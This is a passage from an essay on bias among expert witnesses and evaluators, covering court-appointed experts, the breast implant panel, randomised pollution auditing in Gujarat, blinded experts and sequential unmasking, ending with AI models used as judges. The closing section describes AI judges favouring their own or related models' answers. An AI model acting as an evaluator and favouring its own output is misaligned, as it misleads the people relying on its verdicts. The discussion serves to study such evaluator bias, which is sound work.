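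Access does little for a side that lacks the money to use it. Chin and colleagues note that people accused of crimes often can't afford an expert and must rely on the prosecution's. Contests also tend to encourage spending. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, litigants spent less under rules that resembled an inquisitorial system, and careful defendants won more often, although those rules gave the side with the stronger case a head start. A panel that wants a fair contest would probably have to fund the opponent and limit what both sides spend.

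Penalties need to cover hiding evidence as well as lying about it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who hold separate pieces of evidence. When showing evidence is expensive, adding an opponent can leave the decision-maker worse off. A company alone before a regulator may pay to present moderately good evidence, because the regulator would otherwise assume something worse. If the company expects an opponent's evidence to move the regulator closer to the truth anyway, it may withhold its own to save money.

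A penalty for concealment reverses the effect. A company that hides bad evidence gains only if the regulator keeps overrating it, and an opponent's evidence makes that less likely. In this version of the model, the decision-maker always benefits from having another party. Concealment may come to light only years later, as when American regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A developer that shows a panel three favourable tests and leaves out an unfavourable fourth has not lied, so a penalty for false statements alone would not apply.

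## What changes when the parties no longer choose or pay the expert?

A decision-maker who doubts both sides' experts can appoint another. Neither party can pick a court-appointed expert for a helpful opinion or promise more work in return for one.

*Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) describes a dispute in an American federal court over whether a planned school for children with multiple disabilities would stand on a seismic fault. Leading experts on the two sides disagreed so bitterly that, in the judge's view, they "had become advocates". The judge could have ruled against the plaintiffs for failing to prove their claim, but the defendants had refused to allow the tests that might have proved it. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered them, the results ruled out the danger, and the judge refused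 to stop the construction. The appointed expert was useful here because the court could order tests that the plaintiffs could not get themselves.

### Why American judges seldom appoint experts

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge may appoint an expert whom the parties agree on or one whom the judge chooses. The expert must consent, and the judge must set out the expert's duties in writing or at a conference that the parties can attend. The parties learn what the expert has found and can cross-examine the expert in court. The judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert in shares set by the judge, and the loser usually reimburses the winner. Public money covers the fee only in criminal cases and in disputes over compensation for land taken by the government. According to Justia's *Rule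 706*, federal courts got their first comprehensive scheme for appointing experts in 1946, for criminal cases.

At the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them (20 per cent) had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and 45 of those had done it once. Yet 87 per cent of the judges who answered a second question thought such experts would be helpful in at least some cases. In CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, Cecil recalls finding far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than appointments. Two decades later, Sidak, who had served as a neutral economist in a case before Richard Posner, still described the practice as rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013).

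Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty arranging payment | 14 |
| Noticing the need too late | 13 |
| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

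Timing makes it hard for a court to appoint its own expert. The parties rarely propose an appointment, so a judge may not realise that their experts are hopelessly divided until the trial is about to start. A judge sitting alone can postpone the hearing for a few weeks, but making a jury wait is much harder. Of the 22 judges who made an appointment just before or during a trial, 21 were sitting without a jury.

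Paying a court-appointed expert is awkward because one party usually ends up paying for testimony that hurts its own case. Some parties refused to pay until the judge ordered it, and several judges appointed experts only when both sides consented. If one party has no money, the usual rule that the loser pays can also give the expert a financial reason to favor that party, which is the kind of incentive the appointment was supposed to remove. The expert will collect the full fee only if the poorer side wins, because the other side then pays.

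The number of appointments understates how much the rule affects experts, because the threat of an appointment can also change what parties do. A party with an extreme expert has the most to lose from a neutral one. About a third of the judges who had made one appointment had also used the threat of one to encourage a settlement. One judge who had never appointed an expert found that just raising the possibility led lawyers either to settle or to tone down their expert's position.

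### How often verdicts follow the court's expert

Judges and juries nearly always reach the same conclusion as the court's expert. Cecil and Willging asked the judges they interviewed whether the outcome had been consistent with the expert's advice or testimony, and 51 of the 58 who answered said yes, including the judges in all seven jury trials. Two said no, and both had decided the case on legal grounds. In the other five cases, the expert had given no advice or the judge had combined it with other information. In one case, a court-appointed doctor examined a large group of workers who blamed their illnesses on their working conditions. The jury agreed with the doctor about every worker, sometimes finding for the worker and sometimes for the employer.

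These figures exaggerate the expert's influence. Judges mostly appointed experts when the parties' evidence was missing or evenly balanced, so almost any credible opinion would have tipped the decision. Of the 51 judges who reported agreement, 21 said the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the main one. An experiment by Brekke and colleagues, which Cecil and Willging cite, found that jurors gave no more weight to a court-appointed expert than to one called by a party. The figures also can't show whether the experts were right, since in most of these cases nobody independently knew the answer.

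But even a modest influence matters when the expert is wrong. Chin and colleagues report concerns that choosing the expert may amount to deciding the case, and that a court-appointed expert's professional or ideological biases may escape scrutiny because the expert seems neutral. Cecil and Willging's interviews partly support the second concern. One judge who doubted the whole practice told them that "in most fields, there is no neutral." Fifteen of the 20 judges whose experts had testified mentioned cross-examination, but none suggested that it had troubled the expert.

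### Depending on the court instead of a party

Court appointment stops the parties from selecting the expert, but someone still has to make the selection. In 41 of the 66 appointments for which Cecil and Willging had details, the judge chose without suggestions from the parties, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. Some judges appointed friends or former law clerks, and one asked his wife, who worked in the field, for names. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this had caused harm, but they worried that a judge's acquaintances might represent a narrow range of professional opinion, especially if the judge had met them while working as a lawyer for one kind of client. Choosing from such a group would produce a selection effect even if the judge wanted only a fair answer.

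Nine judges asked medical schools, professional associations or similar bodies for names, an approach Cecil and Willging think is likely to work better. This approach still has a weakness when the profession itself has a stake. For example, a medical association asked to suggest an expert for a malpractice case may favour doctors who are reluctant to fault other doctors.

English civil courts have a compromise, the single joint expert. When both parties want expert evidence on the same issue, Part 35 of the civil procedure rules lets the court order them to share one expert. If the parties can't agree on whom to appoint, the court can choose from a list they have prepared or select someone in another way. Each party may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other party, and both are normally responsible for the fee. The joint expert therefore has two clients who want opposite answers,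 and neither can make the next joint appointment alone. Known partisans are unlikely to get the other side's agreement, but the need for agreement might also keep out a good expert with firm views in favour of one who has avoided controversy.

German courts routinely appoint experts, but they must accept any expert the parties agree on. The parties can challenge an expert on the same grounds that would disqualify a judge. German judges also seem to find experts through recommendations from friends and colleagues, much as American judges did. Cecil and Willging cite the legal scholar John Langbein's account of the German practice.

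An expert who earns a living from court appointments has reason to please the judges who make them, perhaps by picking up on a judge's early impression of a case and confirming it. This bias would be hard to detect. Researchers found bias in psychopathy scores by comparing prosecution experts with defence experts, but an expert who leans toward the judge would favour the prosecution in one case and the defence in the next. The judge would be least likely to notice, because a report that confirmed their own impression would seem sensible to them.

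### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming that silicone had given them diseases of the connective tissue and immune system. By October 1999, more than 27,000 federal cases had gone to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who managed them before trial. In *Neutral Science Panels*, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) studied the panel of four scientists he appointed under Rule 706 and compared it with a smaller panel in Oregon.

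Both sides' views on neutral experts depended on the alternatives. In 1994 one of the manufacturers proposed a national panel, and Pointer declined, partly because it would be expensive. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon were starting to appoint experts, and the women's lawyers feared that those judges would throw out their evidence before a jury could hear it. They asked Pointer for a national panel, and this time the manufacturers objected. In his order, Pointer wondered whether the manufacturers were "mimicking Br'er Rabbit", the folk-tale rabbit who begs his captor not to throw him where he wants to go.

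Pointer gave the search for experts to a six-member selection panel, mostly doctors and scientists, whose members sold their own shares in the twenty or so companies involved. They wanted academic researchers with national reputations and no significant ties to the companies or the lawsuits. They ruled out anyone who had already studied the effects of breast implants, because that person might seem to have prejudged the question. The experts they chose, in immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and toxicology, therefore had to learn about implants from the published research.

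The search in Oregon showed how quickly a field can run out of neutral candidates. A prominent rheumatologist had written in a local newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most of the state's other rheumatologists had endorsed the article. Many immunologists and toxicologists had done research or consulting for the manufacturers. Judge Robert Jones had put his first cousin, a well-known biochemist, in charge of the search, and the lawyers apparently did not object.

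| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Experts' role | Advise one judge on which evidence to admit | Give videotaped testimony for use in trials across the country |
| Time from selection to completion | About four months | Three years |
| Cost of the panel | About $76,000 | Almost $1 million |
| Lawyers for the experts | None | More than $1 million |

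The national panel reported in November 1998. Pointer had asked whether the research gave a scientific basis for concluding that implants caused disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the panel's answer. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The immunologist thought many of the studies were badly designed, and concluded that the evidence did not show that silicone caused a general abnormality in immune cells. The other two members also found little support for the claims. According to Hooper and colleagues, independent scientific panels that later examined related questions reached findings consistent with the national panel's. This agreement is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between an expert and a jury, though all these panels drew on much of the same research.

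The women's lawyers then discovered that a panel member had asked one of the manufacturers for money to support a professional conference unrelated to implants. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* identified the member as Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist at the University of Ottawa, and the manufacturer as the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb. The company replied that the dealings were minimal and proper and concerned arthritis treatments.

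The lawyers asked Pointer to disqualify the member and withdraw the panel's report. He refused in April 1999, the day before the panel was due to begin its videotaped testimony. He ruled that the member's work was objective and unbiased, and that it was understandable that the member hadn't reported the contacts, because the instructions were ambiguous. Panel members were supposed to report any new conflicts to the selection panel, which had disbanded after finishing its work. But Pointer let the women's lawyers question the member about the contacts at length, so future juries could judge for themselves.

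The dispute arose even though the manufacturers had not chosen the scientist and the courts had arranged the scientist's pay. Medical researchers often depend on industry for money, and a lawyer can see a conflict of interest in what a scientist considers ordinary fundraising. A screening form completed at the start can't record a contact that happens two years later.

### When a lone neutral is wrong

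The main objection to a single appointed expert is that there may be nobody to correct the expert's mistakes. Neutral appointment removes the bias that comes from one side choosing the expert, but not the expert's random error. In the earlier example of experts valuing something worth 50, one neutral expert picked at random typically misses by 10 points, while the midpoint between the two sides' selected experts misses by 4.7 if each side consulted five.

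Even if one side consults ten experts and the other can afford only two, the midpoint between the selected experts' estimates typically misses by about 7 points, including the bias in the richer side's favour. The judge may therefore do better with two selected experts than with one neutral expert, as long as both are sincere and splitting the difference makes sense. It often doesn't make sense because the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a building stands on a fault.

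Averaging the opinions of four neutrals with unrelated errors would reduce the typical miss to 5 points. But the four members of the breast implant panel came from different fields and each wrote a separate chapter, so there were no other epidemiologists' opinions to offset a mistake by the epidemiologist.

Supporters of neutral experts reply that appointing one doesn't have to silence the parties. Lawyers obtained the breast implant panel members' personal notes in an early round of questioning, then questioned the panel on video for eight more days. The parties could also still call their own experts at trial, according to Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims Part 22* (1997). English courts can let a party who has good reason to doubt a joint expert's report consult another expert. Three of the American judges in the 1993 study got an independent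 opinion first by asking their expert for a preliminary report, which the expert could revise after reading the reports of the parties' experts.

All this makes the process slower and more expensive, and the richer party can again buy more help than the poorer one. Still, a neutral opinion changes what the parties' experts can achieve. In Bernstein's example of the disputed Picasso, the jury may think the question is close. A neutral expert can correct that impression by reporting that most specialists consider the painting genuine, even if the expert doesn't know who painted it. Pointer was asking for the same kind of answer when he asked whether reasonable scientists might disagree.

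A judge can also reject a neutral expert's view. The epidemiologist advising Judge Jones in Oregon thought that the women's epidemiological experts had generally reasoned in ways their field accepts. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, finding it unreliable on other grounds.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Judges choose which cases get a neutral expert, so the court evidence has no control group. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors visit three times a year and send their findings to the factory and the state regulator.

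The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, an audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and an auditing firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

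The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 with the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
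- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks.

An auditor who invents results on ten visits, each with a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, has an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one. For the bonuses, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

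difference = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) / standard deviation of re-check readings

They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A perfect match scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare false reporting under the two systems.

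| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The bottom two rows show how auditors cheated ("just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit). They falsely reported that factories had narrowly passed, because reporting them as extremely clean might have attracted attention. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 7 per cent of factories above the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found 59 per cent. The reform greatly reduced false reporting, but the remaining cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that some auditors continued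 it.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. These firms knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so when it paid. This makes the trial strong evidence about deliberate slanting, but weaker evidence about adversarial allegiance, which a bonus for honesty may not reduce.

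A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that emissions were also lower in the reformed system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

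The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. Honest reports changed behaviour only where a factory had reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

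### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, the flat fee, the re-checks and the accuracy bonuses. Each factory got either the whole package or none of it, because there were too few factories to test each part separately. The bonuses, however, started a year later than the rest. Pollution readings under the reformed system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the ordinary system. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else could have changed at the start of the year.

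The evidence that the re-checks improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at an ordinary factory reported more accurately at other ordinary factories, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. The extra income from the higher fee can't by itself explain the results, because audit firms that worked under both systems would then have improved under both.

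Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors got the higher fee without any checks, they could go on inventing readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional re-checks. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without enough money to do the work. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is only an argument about incentives, and a cheaper version of the reform might have worked nearly as well.

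The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, but warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They had raised the money for the common pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on factories. The study also lasted only two years. The colleges that did the re-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors, and somebody would then have to check the colleges too.

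The re-checks also relied on a quantity that a second team could measure again within days, which courts seldom have. A panel could repeat an automated test of an AI model in much the same way. But if it asked a second psychologist to re-score an offender on the PCL-R, it would get another opinion. In the 2013 experiment, even experts working for the same side differed by as much as 23 points on one offender. A bonus for matching such a re-check would reward experts for guessing what their colleagues would say.

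## Does hiding the parties' identity remove the bias?

A blinded expert forms an opinion without knowing which side asked for it, so they can favor the client only by guessing who the client is. Unlike the accuracy bonuses in Gujarat, blinding doesn't need a second team that can repeat each measurement.

### How a lawyer would hire a blinded expert

*Blind Expertise* (Robertson, 2010) proposed a way for American lawyers to use blinded experts voluntarily. For example, Paul, the patient who blames his pains on an appendix operation, sues the hospital. His lawyer goes to an intermediary without telling the hospital or the court, says what kind of expert the case needs, supplies a file of the facts and pays in advance for an opinion. The intermediary picks a qualified surgeon who is willing to testify for either side, perhaps at random from a list of competent people. The surgeon reads the file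 without learning who the client is, asks for anything missing and writes a report, which the intermediary sends to the lawyer.

If the report helps Paul, his lawyer can disclose it and call the surgeon as a witness. The surgeon learns who the client is before the hospital's lawyers ask questions, and Paul's lawyer may prepare the surgeon to testify, but the core opinion is already in writing. If the report hurts Paul, his lawyer can keep it secret, like the opinion of any other expert whom a party consults but doesn't call. The lawyer can then hire a conventional expert, settle or give up the case. The hospital's lawyers can use the scheme too.

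Robertson thinks blinding experts needs no change to the rules of evidence or procedure. It also doesn't depend on judges, who seldom appoint experts. Lawyers would choose it out of self-interest, because a favourable blinded opinion should persuade a jury or an opponent, while an unfavourable one costs little more than the expert's fee.

### Which biases the scheme removes

Random choice greatly weakens the selection effect. In Bernstein's example, only eight of 50 specialists would call the disputed Picasso a fake. A lawyer who wants that answer can seek one of them out. If each side instead gets one blinded opinion from a randomly chosen specialist and presents it only if it helps, the side alleging a fake will have an opinion to present only 16 per cent of the time.

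| Blinded testimony the jury hears | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only an expert who says "genuine" | 70.6% |
| One expert on each side | 13.4% |
| No blinded expert | 13.4% |
| Only an expert who says "fake" | 2.6% |

Robertson counts this as an advantage over a single court-appointed expert, because two blinded experts who disagree cancel each other out and can't mislead the jury. The advantage is smaller than the table suggests. If most specialists are right, one neutral expert picked at random is wrong 16 per cent of the time. With two blinded opinions, the jury hears only the wrong answer 2.6 per cent of the time, but in another 27 per cent of cases the blinded evidence doesn't help. A jury that tossed a coin in those cases would still be wrong 16 per cent of the time overall, though it would know which cases were uncertain.

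Adversarial allegiance and deliberate slanting both require the surgeon to know which side to favor, and the surgeon doesn't know this while writing the report. Both can arise once the surgeon learns who the client is, because the surgeon then has a lawyer to rehearse with and more paid work ahead. By then the surgeon can't easily change the conclusion in the written report, but still has some freedom over what to stress. This matters because in some of the experiments on allegiance, experts favored their side more clearly in the evidence they stressed than in their ratings.

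Blinded experts also keep their own views. A psychologist who strongly opposes the death penalty will still oppose it after reading an anonymous file. Choosing experts at random stops either side from picking that psychologist, but the draw may still help one side in a given case. Blinding doesn't reduce noise either, so two blinded experts could score the same offender very differently.

### What happens to unwanted opinions

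Lawyers could reintroduce selection bias by asking for blinded opinions until they got one they liked. A lawyer who needs an expert to call a Picasso fake would have an even chance of finding one by asking four blinded experts.

To prevent this, Robertson proposes that a party presenting a blinded expert must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question. A party that presents no blinded expert may keep them all secret. If the lawyer got a favorable opinion only from the fourth blinded expert, the jury would learn that the other three had called the painting genuine. Robertson expects few lawyers to consult that many. After one bad opinion, a lawyer can present a conventional expert without disclosing it, which will usually help more than presenting a second blinded expert who contradicts the first.

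The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide that promotes the scheme to litigators, describes a stricter version. A lawyer who gets an unfavourable opinion can't request another blinded one, and the intermediary provides an affidavit that it consulted only one expert.

Under either version, the jury doesn't hear the unfavourable opinion if the party goes back to a conventional expert. Robertson accepts this because lawyers are more likely to try blinding if a bad result can't hurt them. The scheme is optional, so a party may have used a conventional expert only because its lawyer never considered blinding. If every party tried blinding first, a jury could treat the use of a conventional expert as a sign that the blinded expert's opinion had been unfavourable.

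### Do jurors trust blinded experts more?

Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors from across the United States an online video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. Each juror saw a randomly assigned version in which the patient's expert, the doctor's expert, or neither was blinded. The researchers also varied whether the judge explained blinding.

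Jurors found blinded experts significantly more credible, whichever side they testified for. When neither expert was blinded, 46 per cent of jurors found negligence. A blinded expert for the patient doubled the odds of a verdict against the doctor, which would raise that share to about 63 per cent. A blinded expert for the doctor halved the odds, which would lower it to about 30 per cent. Blinding also raised or lowered the simulated damages by more than $100,000. Robertson and Yokum conclude that using a blinded expert may benefit a litigant even if the judge gives no special instruction.

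The experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy. The doctor in the staged case was negligent, so a blinded expert who testified for the doctor drew jurors away from the right verdict. Outside the experiment, a blinded expert would presumably be less likely to defend a negligent doctor, but the researchers assigned each expert a side in advance. Jurors gave more weight to an expert described as blinded, which is justified only if blinded experts give better opinions.

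A follow-up, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), had mock juries deliberate on a civil case. Blinding substantially affected their discussions, and jurors again viewed blinded experts as more credible, though other facts of the case and jurors' competing cultural values also mattered a great deal. In a criminal case, where mock jurors gave individual verdicts, a blinded defence expert made a not-guilty verdict more likely, but a blinded prosecution expert had no similar effect. The burden of proof may explain the difference, since one credible expert can be enough to raise a reasonable doubt but not to remove every doubt.

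### Are blinded experts more accurate?

The US National Institute of Justice funded an experiment on this question. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) gave scientists a problem with a known answer. A defendant is accused of stealing company secrets, and face-recognition software has identified the defendant as having used a certain stairwell. About 10 per cent of the people in the building used it. The software correctly identifies 99 per cent of those who did, but wrongly identifies 11 per cent of those who didn't. The scientists had to estimate the probability that the defendant used the stairwell.

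Out of 1,000 people in the building, 100 would have used the stairwell, and the software would identify 99 of them. It would also identify 99 of the 900 who stayed out. The probability is therefore

99 / (99 + 99) = 50 per cent

Wong and colleagues received 580 usable answers from people reached through nine scientific societies. More than half of them had served as expert witnesses. The researchers randomly told participants that the prosecution had hired them, that the defence had hired them, or nothing about who had hired them. About half also learned, before answering, that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously chosen 50 per cent. The rest answered first, then saw the panel's answer and could change their own.

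The researchers measured error as the distance from 50, in percentage points.

| Who had hired the expert | Average error without the panel's answer | Average error after seeing it first |
|---|---|---|
| The defence | 32.6 | 28.3 |
| Not stated | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| The prosecution | 34.8 | 33.3 |

The experiment found no clear benefit from blinding. Prosecution experts missed by about 3.7 points more than defence experts, but the overall effect of the assigned side was not statistically significant (p = .09). Blinded experts did not differ significantly from either side. When the researchers excluded 98 people who had answered 10 per cent and might have misunderstood the question, the effect of the assigned side was weaker still (p = .15).

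This is poor evidence that blinding fails, because the analysis measured the size of the experts' errors but not their direction. It therefore can't show whether experts moved toward the side that had supposedly hired them. If every prosecution expert had answered 90 per cent and every defence expert 10 per cent, both groups would have missed by 40 points, and the comparison would have shown no effect of the assigned side.

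The experiment also gave experts little reason or opportunity to favour one side. They filled in an online form, which took 18 minutes on average, and never met a lawyer. Their task was a maths problem with one right answer, and 88 per cent of those who answered without help got it wrong. About 30 per cent gave answers between 85 and 100 per cent, apparently because they ignored how few people had used the stairwell. Such mistakes have little in common with those of a psychologist who rounds up doubtful items on the PCL-R. Participants who had experience as expert witnesses missed the right answer by almost six points more than those who did not.

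Seeing the panel's answer helped a little, reducing the average error from 33.7 to 27.7 points among people who had already answered. Many must therefore have stayed far from 50 even after learning that 12 scientists had agreed on it. These people saw only the panel's conclusion, whereas the panel members had exchanged their arguments anonymously in writing. Ten of the 12 panel members were right at the start, and all were right by the second round, though only one of the two who changed had been persuaded by the others' arguments.

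Wong and colleagues can't tell whether participants who changed their answers had understood the problem or had just deferred to the panel. This would matter on an oversight panel, because members who defer to each other add votes but no independent judgment.

Wong and colleagues also review evidence that is more favourable to blinding. In an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2009), participants investigated a case of academic misconduct either for one side or as neutrals. Compared with the neutrals, those working for one side recounted the facts in a way that favoured it, and their verdicts also leaned towards it. This supports the idea that people without a side are less biased, though the participants were only playing a role.

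Wong and colleagues also treat the independent rereading of asbestos X-rays as a test of blinding. But Gitlin's team did that research for defence lawyers, as Robertson and Yokum point out. Part of the huge gap between its specialists' readings and those of the claimants' doctors may therefore reflect who chose the readers.

### Looking at the evidence before the context

An expert can learn which answer someone expects without knowing who the client is. In a British study that Wong and colleagues describe, fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examined prints they had judged in earlier casework. This time, someone suggested that the prints were a known false match. Most examiners changed their judgment from a match to no match. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showing an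 influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects.

Sometimes the examiner needs the biasing information. A fingerprint examiner must look at both the smudged print from a crime scene and the suspect's print to compare them. But the suspect's print is usually much clearer, and an examiner who has seen it may start to find the same features in the smudge. The examiner then uses the suspect's print to interpret the evidence against the suspect, which is circular.

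Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a remedy for DNA analysis that controls the order in which the examiner sees things. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out a version called linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's print.
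2. The examiner writes down its distinctive features.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis only within limits, and must document any change.

Recording the first analysis matters as much as doing it before seeing the suspect's print. If the examiner finds three new features in the smudge after seeing the print, a court can see that they were missing from the first analysis and ask why. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) links the FBI's greater use of this approach partly to the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose fingerprint the FBI wrongly matched to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official review found that circular reasoning played a role in the error.

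*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a computer system that puts these steps into practice. Examiners can't see names, and they see a reference print only after analysing the mark from the crime scene. They still see the computer's score for how well each candidate matches, which could also bias them. The organisation that runs the system is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, but the effect needs more research.

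An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should receive only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a pathologist examines the body before learning the circumstances of the death. An AI oversight panel could apply the same rule by having graders score a model's answers before reading the developer's explanation.

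Examining the evidence before the context can't help much when the evidence is inconclusive by itself. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* tested how experts decide the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide, in cases with a single gunshot wound. Participants relied more on the context than on the autopsy. Even those who saw the autopsy first changed their conclusions to fit the context. This may have been reasonable, because a single wound may not reveal who fired the gun. Recording the first judgment at least shows how much of the final opinion comes from the autopsy and how much from the police's account.

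### When experts can guess the client

Academic journals have trouble keeping identities secret even when their rules require it. Double-blind peer review is meant to hide authors and reviewers from each other. *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals* cites a 2002 study by Katz and colleagues of manuscripts submitted to two radiology journals with this policy. In 34 per cent of them, something definitely or possibly gave away the authors or their institution. Some contained the authors' initials, identified earlier papers as the authors' own or showed the institution's name in a figure.

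O'Connor and colleagues later surveyed reviewers for the American Journal of Neuroradiology, who correctly identified the authors in 90.3 per cent of cases and the institution in 86.8 per cent. These figures may count only cases where the reviewer guessed, so the share of all reviewers who knew whose paper they had could be lower. Self-citation was a common clue.

Legal files can reveal the client too. Paul's lawyer decides what goes into the file, and an experienced surgeon may recognise a patient's case from the documents it stresses or the question it asks. An AI model's style may similarly reveal its developer, whether the judge is a person or another model. If experts can identify the client, blinding can be worse than not blinding, because they may still favour that client while jurors give their opinions extra weight. The intermediary could test for this by asking each expert to guess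 the client before revealing the answer. With two equally likely clients, about half the guesses should be right by chance, so a much higher share would show that the blinding wasn't working.

Some experts need information that makes blinding impossible. A psychologist may have to interview the offender, who could mention which lawyer arranged the meeting. An evaluator of an AI company's safety practices may need to question its staff. The panel can still blind part of the work. One person could conduct the interviews and remove identifying details from the transcripts before another person scores them, though the scorer would miss anything the transcripts did not capture.

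### Who checks the intermediary?

A blinded expert can be trusted only as far as the intermediary who chooses the expert and hides the parties' identity. Wong and colleagues describe a version of Robertson's scheme with an independent body, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, as the intermediary. The Civil Jury Project suggests that the intermediary keep a balance of clients and advisers from both sides of litigation, and that the staff who choose experts not deal with the lawyers. It also suggests that the intermediary screen experts for signs of objectivity, such as recommendations from lawyers on both sides.

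Concern for its reputation keeps an intermediary honest only if others can discover when it cheats. The Civil Jury Project argues that an intermediary has every incentive to protect its reputation, but one that depends on repeat business could quietly keep lenient experts on its list or hint to an expert who the client is, and neither the court nor the opponent would easily notice. The temptation grows as jurors trust blinding more, since lawyers will pay more for a blinded opinion that can double their odds of winning. If lawyers can also choose among competing intermediaries, they may prefer the ones whose experts tend to help them, much as factories in Gujarat could choose lenient auditors. A public body could instead publish its list of experts and let outsiders watch the random draw, but it would still need a way to prove that nobody had told the expert who was asking.

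## Do AI models used as judges favour a side?

A researcher can blind an AI model by deleting a name from the prompt, without the intermediary needed to blind a surgeon. An AI judge is a language model that decides which answer or argument is right. It usually reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, though some researchers have it score a single answer, say from 1 to 7. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and select examples for training new ones.

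An AI judge earns no fee, so it is an interested evaluator only in a looser sense than a retained expert. If it comes from the same developer as the model it judges, its verdicts affect how good that developer's product looks. The two models may also have been trained on the same data, or one on the other's output, or the judge may be grading its own answers. It could then favour one side without any incentive, because it is more likely to rate text like its own as correct.

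### Grading its own answers

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own summaries of news articles, and that models better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Early studies like this one could not separate bias from good judgment, since a model that writes the best answers should usually pick its own.

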